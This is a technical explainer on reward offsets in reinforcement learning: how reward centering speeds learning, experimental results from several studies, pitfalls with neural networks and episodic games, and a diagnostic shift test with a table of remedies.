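The same relation explains the gain in speed. When the learner updates every entry once per sweep, an ordinary Q-learner multiplies a shared error by 1 − α·(1 − γ). With value-based centering, the factor is

1 − α·(1 − γ + η·n)

because R̄ rises or falls along with the estimates and pushes them back. In the two-move game with α = 0.1, the shared error now halves in about 33 sweeps instead of 693. There is an upper limit: in this simplified setting, if α·(1 − γ + η·n) exceeds 2, each correction overshoots and the error grows.

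The formal guarantee applies when the agent keeps its estimates in a table, the step sizes shrink suitably, and the data come from a fixed policy that can eventually take the agent from any combination of state and move to any other. An agent that mostly follows its own changing estimates doesn't have a fixed policy, so for most practical learners the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Tests on small tasks

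Naik and colleagues first tested how accurately the two procedures estimate values in the seven-state task. They ran each learner 50 times for 50,000 steps with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, using the step size that worked best for uncentered learning. The starting error was on the order of r(π)/(1 − γ), which is 25 at γ = 0.99.

When the data came from the evaluated policy, both kinds of centering reduced the error much faster than no centering. The final error with simple centering was slightly higher, because R̄ kept fluctuating and added noise to the updates. A learner given the true average of 0.25 from the start had a low error immediately.

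With data from the policy that goes right 70% of the time, the error under simple centering fell quickly, rose sharply and then fell again. R̄ had started at 0, passed the correct value of 0.25 and settled at around 0.5. Value-based centering kept R̄ much closer to 0.25, and its error fell more smoothly.

The remaining tests used Q-learning with value-based centering. In the queuing task, jobs of four priorities arrive at a group of servers. The agent receives a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8 for accepting a job, depending on its priority, and 0 for rejecting it. Accepting a low-priority job may leave no free server for a higher-priority one. Each run lasted 80,000 steps, and the researchers recorded the highest Q value in each state visited during the last tenth of the run.

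| Discount factor γ | Learned values without centering | The same, times 1 − γ | Learned values with centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.78 | 2.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 12.95 | 2.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 2.7 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 2.7 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1434.47 | 1.4 | 0.51 |

Multiplying the uncentered values by 1 − γ gives roughly the agent's estimate of its average reward. This estimate drops by almost half at γ = 0.999, most likely because the values were only about halfway to their correct level when training ended. Without centering, the agent did worse as γ approached 1. Centering the rewards gave results at least as good at every discount factor, and it also worked at γ = 1.

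Naik and colleagues then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward in the queuing task and subtracted the constant when comparing scores. The uncentered learning curves differed substantially between the five versions, while the centered ones were nearly the same. R̄ quickly reached the new average in each version.

Three other continuing tasks gave similar results with more complex learners:

| Task | Reward | Learner | Without centering | With centering |
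|---|---|---|---|---|
| PuckWorld: push a puck to changing goals | Minus the distance to the goal | Linear | Worse at high γ | No loss at high γ |
| Pendulum: swing a rod upright and hold it | Minus the angle from upright | DQN | Worse above γ = 0.9 | No loss at high γ |
| Catch: move a crate under falling fruit | 1 for a catch, −1 for a miss | Linear and DQN | Depends on the shift | About the same for all shifts |

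Linear Catch is an exception, because the uncentered learner did well with the original rewards even at high discount factors. Most steps in Catch give a reward of 0, so the average reward is already close to zero and centering changes the rewards little. When the researchers subtracted 2 from every reward, the uncentered learner's performance varied a lot with the discount factor.

Centered values barely depend on the discount factor γ, so changing γ during training also becomes practical. Naik and colleagues suggest that an agent could start with a low γ to learn quickly and raise it later, but they didn't test this.

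### Tests on robots and Atari games

Wan and colleagues tested value-based centering on their 15 continuing Mujoco tasks and on six Atari games, which they also turned into continuing tasks. Yi Wan also co-authored the original study, so this isn't a fully independent test. The gains below compare the average reward over all of training with and without centering, using a random policy's average reward as the zero point. No constant was added to the rewards in these runs.

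| Algorithm | Mujoco, mean gain | Mujoco without Swimmer | Mujoco, median gain | Atari, mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 28% | 10% | |
| TD3 | 22% | 17% | 11% | |
| SAC | 158% | 7% | 3% | 22% |
| PPO | 9% | 7% | 4% | 19% |
| DQN | | | | 11% |

Almost all of SAC's mean gain comes from Swimmer, where the gain was 2,273% because the uncentered agent barely beat the random policy. The medians are a fairer guide to the modest improvement a designer can expect when nobody has added a constant to the rewards.

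Even the medians may slightly overstate the benefit of centering. Each figure compares the best settings with centering against the best without it. Wan and colleagues tried three discount factors and five step sizes for R̄ with centering, but only two discount factors without it. The best of 15 combinations tends to look better than the best of two, even if centering has no effect.

The gains on Humanoid are more convincing than those on Swimmer. With automatic resets, centering improved DDPG by 103%, TD3 by 110%, SAC by 58% and PPO by 13%. A random policy on Humanoid already earns about 4.6 per step, while good agents earn about 8, so the values of different states have a large part in common even without an added constant. Naik and colleagues also saw their clearest gain on Humanoid in a preliminary test of PPO on six robots.

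Centering had a far larger effect when the researchers deliberately offset the rewards. On the ten tasks with resets, adding or subtracting 100 changed the centered agents' final performance by less than 8%. Without centering, adding 100 lowered performance by between 11% and 137%. The centered results varied more on the five tasks without resets. On Swimmer, adding 100 lowered PPO's performance by 19% and raised DDPG's by 62%, but normal training was unreliable on that task.

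Centering also reduced but didn't eliminate the damage from a high discount factor. On Humanoid with automatic resets, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced performance by 42% to 75% without centering and by 3% to 13% with it. But even with centering, PPO lost 14% on Ant, a four-legged robot, and SAC lost 51% on HumanoidStandup, in which a humanoid robot has to get up from the floor. Naik and colleagues found no such losses in their smaller tasks. A higher γ gives distant rewards more weight, and centering doesn't make them easier to predict. Wan and colleagues conclude that tuning the discount factor is still worthwhile.

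They also compared three ways to estimate the amount to subtract. The reference-state method, which follows relative Q-learning, picks a fixed batch of states and moves before training and subtracts the average of their current Q values. The table gives mean gains on MuJoCo, leaving out Swimmer.

| Method | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD error | 28% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| Running mean of rewards | 20% | 16% | 3% | 5% |
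| Reference states | 29% | 14% | 0% | 4% |

Estimating the average reward from the TD error worked best overall, but the running mean did nearly as well for TD3 and PPO. Wan and colleagues were surprised that the running mean worked for DDPG, TD3 and SAC, which learn from old data. Those agents calculated the mean from the rewards they were currently collecting, with a policy close to the one they were learning about, so the bias was probably small. The reference-state method, which the researchers tested only in its simplest form, was less consistent and lowered DQN's average score on Atari by 6%.

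### Trouble with batches and networks

When the value estimates are stored in a table, the change in R̄ is always η times the change in the estimates. The formula for the removed fraction F depends on this relationship, which does not hold for neural networks.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) distinguish the usual TD error from the change an update makes to an estimate, divided by the step size. The two are equal when the estimates are stored in a table. With a linear learner, which weights its input signals and adds them, the second quantity is the TD error times the sum of the squared signals, so four signals of 1 make it four times as large as the TD error. In a batch, each example also changes the estimates for all the others, and a network's nonlinear layers make the change even harder to predict. When Rojas and Lee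 trained DQN on the Atari game Breakout, the two quantities differed more in a network with 6.7 million weights than in one with 0.4 million.

The usual program averages the TD errors over a batch and uses the result to update R̄. If this average doesn't match how the value estimates changed, R̄ drifts away from the level that fits them. The next TD errors are then computed with the wrong R̄, and the mistakes can build up.

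Rojas and Lee's remedy measures the actual change:

1. Update the network as usual, using the TD errors of the batch.
2. Compute the new estimates for the same batch and subtract the old ones.
3. Add η times the average difference to R̄.

The new update takes one extra pass through the network. In Breakout, with a learner that used no discounting, the usual update made R̄ diverge and the new one largely prevented this. That experiment had four runs for each starting value of R̄. But when Rojas and Lee tested discounted Q-learning with reward centering on Pong, the usual update was stable and only scored lower.

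The risk for ordinary reward centering therefore looks moderate. Wan and colleagues used the usual batch average throughout, and centering raised DQN's mean score on Atari. Its effect on DQN was close to zero in Breakout and Pong, though, so a better update may help in those games. Plotting R̄ during training is a useful check when using centering with a network. If R̄ moves far outside the range of the rewards, the estimate is failing. DQN also needs a larger η than a table, because averaging over a batch makes each update of R̄ small. Naik and colleagues tried values from 1 to 16 for DQN and no more than 1 for tables.

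### Learning only differences between values

Another approach is to never learn the shared level. The difference critic that Höftmann and colleagues paired with PPO uses a network to turn each of two states into a list of numbers, then multiplies the difference between the lists by a set of weights. Anything that both states share cancels in the subtraction.

PPO still needs a value for each state to calculate advantages. The simplest solution is to set the value of the first state in a stretch of play to 0 and measure the other states' values relative to it. The advantages are then too high by (1 − γ)·V(s₀) times a sum of discount weights, where V(s₀) is the missing value of the first state. An added constant raises V(s₀), so it inflates the advantages about as much as it would with an ordinary critic that hadn't begun to learn the constant. This adds noise to the policy's updates, even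 though the constant doesn't affect the critic's training.

Höftmann and colleagues reduce this noise by comparing the first states of all the episodes in a batch and giving each episode its own starting level. The values in a batch then share a single unknown constant, and subtracting the mean advantage removes most of its effect. In their tests, this correction usually helped, but PPO learned some games well without it.

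Unlike reward centering, this method doesn't change the rewards, so it can't change the best policy in a game that ends. The researchers tested it only with PPO on Atari, and didn't try deliberately adding a constant to the rewards. The results were uneven. The new critic raised the score on Video Pinball from about 37,000 to 139,000 but lowered it on Centipede from about 4,400 to 1,200.

### Bias weights and baselines

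A network's output bias could in principle store the whole shared level, but Naik and colleagues give two reasons why it doesn't replace centering. The bias generally converges to a number that depends on the network's other inputs, and this number need not be r(π)/(1 − γ). Training also changes all the other weights while the bias is still moving, so they absorb part of the shared level.

R̄ also has to change much less than the bias does, and it has its own step size, which a designer can raise without making the rest of the network unstable.

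In policy-gradient methods, a baseline largely removes the constant's effect on the policy, but the critic that supplies the baseline still has to learn the constant. Centering the rewards helps the critic by removing that need, and it leaves the true advantages unchanged.

In Wan and colleagues' study, PPO already used a learned baseline and normalized advantages, yet adding 100 to every reward reduced its performance by 15% to 70% on the ten tasks with resets. With centering, the largest loss on those tasks was about 2%. Naik and colleagues also expect centering to help REINFORCE, which has no critic, in continuing tasks, but nobody had shown this when they wrote.

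### Games that end

Centering shifts every reward, so it can change the best policy when the agent's play affects the length of the game. In the maze with −1 per step, R̄ converges to −1, so centering has the same effect as adding 1 to every reward. Each step then earns 0, and the agent has no incentive to leave.

For γ below 1, a program can avoid this by adding the missing constants to the last reward, which becomes r − R̄/(1 − γ) instead of r − R̄. This keeps the best policy the same, but it can defeat the purpose of centering. With γ = 0.99, the routes to the maze's near and far exits originally have returns of −1.99 and −4.90. Subtracting an R̄ of −1 and correcting the last reward changes these to 98.01 and 95.10. The original returns were already small because the game is short, and centering with this correction has added 100 to both.

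Wan and colleagues avoided the problem by letting the game continue after a fall. This makes centering safe but changes the task. With automatic resets, SAC agents trained on the continuing version of Humanoid fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps and earned a reward of 8.0 per step. Agents trained on the episodic version fell about once and earned 6.2 per step. Training on the continuing version therefore may not produce a robot that stays on its feet.

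## Testing whether an offset is slowing learning and choosing a remedy

Centering rewards can change the best policy in a game that ends, so a designer should check that an offset is the problem before removing it. Slow learning has many other causes. In the Swimmer task without resets, for example, Wan and colleagues found that one of the robot's angles could drift without limit, reaching about −50 radians in one run. When they converted each angle to its equivalent within a single turn, TD3's final performance rose by 347% with no change to the rewards.

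### The shift test

The test is to train the same agent on three versions of a game, with −k, 0 and +k added to every reward. The game must either never end or have a fixed length, so that the shift doesn't change the best policy.

1. Set k to the agent's average reward per step in an earlier run.
2. Tune the step size separately for each version, trying about five values with three random seeds each.
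3. Train each version at its best step size with at least ten new seeds.
4. Subtract the shift from the recorded rewards.
5. Compare the whole learning curves as well as the final scores.

With this k, the −k version removes most of the offset and the +k version doubles it. In the two-move game with rewards of 11 and 12, an agent that always goes right earns 12 per step, so k is 12. The rewards become −1 and 0 in the −k version and 23 and 24 in the +k version. If the average reward is already close to zero, there is little offset to remove, and k can match the range of the rewards instead. Naik and colleagues chose shifts roughly in proportion to the rewards, so the largest was 8 in the queuing task and 4 in Catch.

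Tuning matters because an offset can make a good step size too large. If the three versions learn equally fast after tuning, changing the step size is the simplest remedy. That would not have been enough in the queuing task, where Naik and colleagues found large differences between the offsets over a broad range of step sizes. The final comparison needs new seeds because the best of the five step sizes may have come out ahead through a few lucky runs. The test takes 45 tuning runs, which can be short, and 30 full runs.

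Naik and colleagues illustrate the correction in step 4 with rewards that include 2, 0 and 3. Adding 5 turns these into 7, 5 and 8, so the agent appears to do much better even though its play hasn't changed. If the program records only episode totals, the designer should subtract the shift times the number of steps from each total.

A Q-learner with a table can reach the right values at any offset, so runs with different offsets may end with similar scores even if one took much longer to learn. The early part of the learning curve shows this difference. Averaging the reward over all of training, as Naik and colleagues did, also measures speed.

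If the agent learns fastest with −k and slowest with +k, the existing offset is probably slowing it down. If it learns fastest with no shift, it is sensitive to offsets but the current zero point is good.

### A control for the shift test

A difference between the three versions doesn't show how the shift caused it, so the designer runs a fourth set as a control. In these runs, the designer adds c, equal to k or −k, to every reward and the fixed constant c/(1 − γ) to the value output. In a continuing task, the second constant cancels the shift's effect on every TD error.

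The program has to add the constant wherever it uses a value estimate, including estimates from older copies of the network and second critics. It should use the same step size as the unshifted runs. With the same seed, the control and the unshifted run should start out almost identically. They may differ more later because of rounding. Near 10,000, for example, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.001 apart. The designer should therefore compare averages over several seeds.

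If the control learns as fast as the unshifted agent, the offset was to blame. If it doesn't, there are several places to look:

- The program may clip the shifted rewards, or divide them by a running standard deviation that the shift has changed.
- If the constant is in the network's trainable output bias, weight decay may be pulling it back towards zero.
- The policy update may use raw returns and ignore the critic. For REINFORCE, the constant has to go into the baseline.
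- The game may end. With n steps left in a game of fixed length, the right constant is c·(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). If play affects the length, the shift has probably changed the task.

When removing an offset changes the task, the resulting improvement can look like faster learning. *ProRL* (2026), a paper on recommending paths of items, describes agents that collected more reward by making the path longer, because the average reward per step was positive. The researchers subtracted the average so that extra steps would bring no expected gain. Removing the offset was the right choice there, but the agent improved because its goal had changed, so the improvement is weak evidence about learning speed.

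The control can also test for an offset that nobody added on purpose. The designer adds the average reward divided by 1 − γ to the value output. If learning speeds up, the existing offset was slowing it. Because the rewards stay the same, this can't change the best policy, even in a game that ends. In such a game, though, the constant will be too large near the end.

### What to log

One test compares the critic's average value estimate with the policy's true average value. In a continuing task, the true average over the states the policy visits is exactly r(π)/(1 − γ), where r(π) is the average reward per step. If the average reward is 12 and γ is 0.99, the true average is 1200, so estimates that average 300 have reached only a quarter of it. Naik and colleagues recommend measuring values in recently visited states, since estimates for rarely visited states can stay close to their starting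 values. When the average reward is near zero, the difference between the estimated and true averages is more useful than their ratio.

A large value loss and a small policy loss together suggest an offset, but both losses can be misleading. If every value estimate is 1000 too low, the squared error is about 1,000,000 with full returns as targets but only about 100 with one-step targets, because those targets are too low by nearly the same amount. PPO's policy loss starts each round near zero when the program normalizes advantages, even if the policy gradient is large.

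**Gradient norms.** The norm is the gradient's length, which shows how strongly each loss pushes on the weights. The designer should record it before clipping, separately for the policy and the critic, along with the share of updates that the program clips.

It helps to count how often the agent tries each move in a few common states during the first 1% of training. If the agent keeps repeating its first moves with +k but tries a wider range of moves with −k, the offset is affecting exploration. If the counts are similar but learning speeds differ, approximation error or gradient noise is the more likely cause.

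A mean value that climbs in a nearly straight line can also be a sign of value clipping. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), some PPO programs limit how far a value estimate can move from its previous level, and the limit is in the same units as the values. With a limit of 0.2 per round of data, a critic needs about 5,000 rounds to rise by 1000, which is over 10 million steps at 2,048 steps per round. Wan and colleagues had switched value clipping off, so it doesn't explain the drop in PPO's performance in their study.

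### A shared limit on gradients

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) traced an effect of reward shifts to a detail of their PPO code. Their agents defended a simulated ten-node computer network against an attacker who took over nodes one by one. The defender could scan the network or restore a node, and in an extended version could also place a decoy. It earned 1 for each step that ended with no compromised nodes and 0 otherwise. Every episode lasted 100 steps, so adding a constant to every reward did not change the best policy.

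The researchers tried adding 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1 and −1.5 to every reward, with 25 runs per setting. They scored each agent by the number of compromised nodes, counting during each step and at its end and using the higher count. This score doesn't depend on the rewards, so it needs no correction for the shift.

At first, the constant had a large effect on performance. Bates and colleagues explain it as follows:

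1. If the network stays fully compromised, the agent receives c on every step, so the value of that state is about c/(1 − γ).
2. The critic starts near 0, so a nonzero c produces large errors and a large value gradient.
3. The standard program limits the combined length of the value and policy gradients. When the value gradient is large, the program shrinks both.

Suppose the limit is 0.5, the policy gradient has length 0.3, the value gradient has length 0.4, and they affect separate weights. Their combined length is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the program clips nothing. If a shift makes the value gradient ten times as long, the combined length rises to about 4.01. The program then multiplies both gradients by about 0.125, which shortens the policy gradient from 0.3 to about 0.037.

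(Adam mostly cancels a constant reduction, so harm is more likely when the reduction varies between batches.)

Bates and colleagues gave the policy and critic separate networks with separate gradient limits, and retuned some other settings. The table shows the average number of compromised nodes after these changes, for agents that could place decoys (lower is better). The last column gives the ratio of the value gradient's norm to the policy gradient's norm over the final fifth of training.

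| Constant added | Attacker moves first | Defender moves first | Mixed order | Gradient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.21 | 0.15 | 2.02 | 7.7 |
| 0 | 1.13 | 0.00 | 2.69 | 4.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 2.40 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 2.67 | 9.7 |
| −1.5 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 4.98 | 14.4 |

The constant no longer made much difference, except that −1.5 did clearly worse in the mixed order. Without decoys, all five constants gave the same scores in every order, apart from one failed run out of 25 with −1.5 when the defender moved first.

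The gradient ratios support the explanation. Under a shared limit of 0.5, a ratio of 4.3 leaves a policy gradient of at most 0.11, and a ratio of 14.4 leaves at most 0.035. But the ratio can also rise because the policy gradient shrinks. The researchers suggest that the original reward is easiest to learn from because it gives the fully compromised network a value of 0, which is also the critic's initial estimate. Their suggestion accounts better for the start of training than for the end, when most agents were keeping the network safe in the easier settings.

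The study doesn't show that separate limits alone fixed the problem, because the researchers also retuned the agent. The retuning may have included lowering the discount factor, since they calculate the values with γ = 0.92 but their main PPO settings use 0.99. That would have made the shift's effect on the values eight times smaller, because adding −1.5 to every reward lowers them by about 19 at γ = 0.92 and by 150 at γ = 0.99.

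An earlier test in the same paper also complicates the explanation. Bates and colleagues added 10 to a reward of −1 per compromised node, apparently with the standard program, and the agents did slightly better in five of six comparisons. Adding −1 to the original reward did little harm. The paper gives no scores for the failed runs that led to the change, so the size of the original problem is unclear.

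A more direct test of the explanation would have been to add c/(1 − γ) to the critic's output and keep the shared gradient limit. Anyone with a similar problem can try adding this constant first, since it takes less work than redesigning the networks. Wan and colleagues also clipped PPO's gradients at 0.5, so a shared limit may have contributed to the damage from their offset of 100.

### Choosing a remedy

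The choice of remedy depends first on whether the game can end early. If it can, and the current rewards describe the intended goal, changing the starting values is safer than changing the rewards. If someone added the constant by mistake and it now rewards the agent for playing longer, the designer should subtract it, because the rewards now define the wrong task.

The constant needs a running estimate only if it is unknown or drifting. A plain running mean is reasonable when the data come from a similar policy, and Farrahi and Mahmood used one in their continuing version of SAC.

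Stored experience causes a problem when the offset changes. Suppose the constant rises from 0 to 10 while the memory still holds older rewards. Subtracting 10 from every stored reward makes the older moves look 10 points worse than they were. If the designer knows when the constant changed, the program should subtract each period's own constant from its rewards before training. The same applies to a log that combines several versions of a game. If nobody knows when the constant changed, discarding the oldest data is safer than subtracting a different running average from each period, because that average also rises when the agent improves.

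Evidence is most limited for logged data. Wan and colleagues tested only agents that collected their own experience, and left learning from fixed logs in continuing tasks to future work. The table's recommendations for logged data therefore rest more on theory and on results from other kinds of task.

| Case | Remedy | Reason | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing game, known fixed offset | Subtract it, or add c/(1 − γ) to the value output | Either removes the constant exactly | Values stay far from zero because the game's own average reward is large |
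| Continuing game, value-based learner, unknown or drifting offset | Center with the TD error | The estimate follows the policy the agent is learning about | The estimated average leaves the range of the rewards |
| Continuing game, actor-critic learner, fresh data, drifting offset | Center with a running mean and normalize advantages | The critic no longer has to learn the level, and the policy ignores what remains | All values rise or fall together after each change in the offset |
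| Policy-gradient learner without a critic, fresh data | Use a running mean of returns, or the mean of other games from the same position, as a baseline | It cancels the offset without changing the average update | The policy soon puts nearly all its probability on the first moves it tried |
| Game of fixed length, known offset | Subtract it, and include the time left in the state | Every policy receives the same total from the constant | The critic gives one value to positions with very different amounts of time left |
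| Game that play can shorten or prolong, rewards correct | Keep the rewards and raise or lower the starting values | A shift could reward or punish longer games | Estimates near the end stay far from the returns that follow |
| Value-based learner, logged data, continuing game | Subtract a fixed estimate of the average, and discourage moves missing from the log | The estimate need not be exact, but lower rewards can make unfamiliar moves look better | The agent often chooses moves that rarely appear in the log |
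| Policy-gradient learner, logged data | Use importance weights with a baseline | Without the weights, a constant can change the policy that training ends with | A few samples carry most of the weight |
| PPO with one gradient limit for policy and critic | Correct the value level, or clip the two gradients separately | Large value errors can shrink the policy update | The policy gradient after clipping gets smaller as the offset grows |
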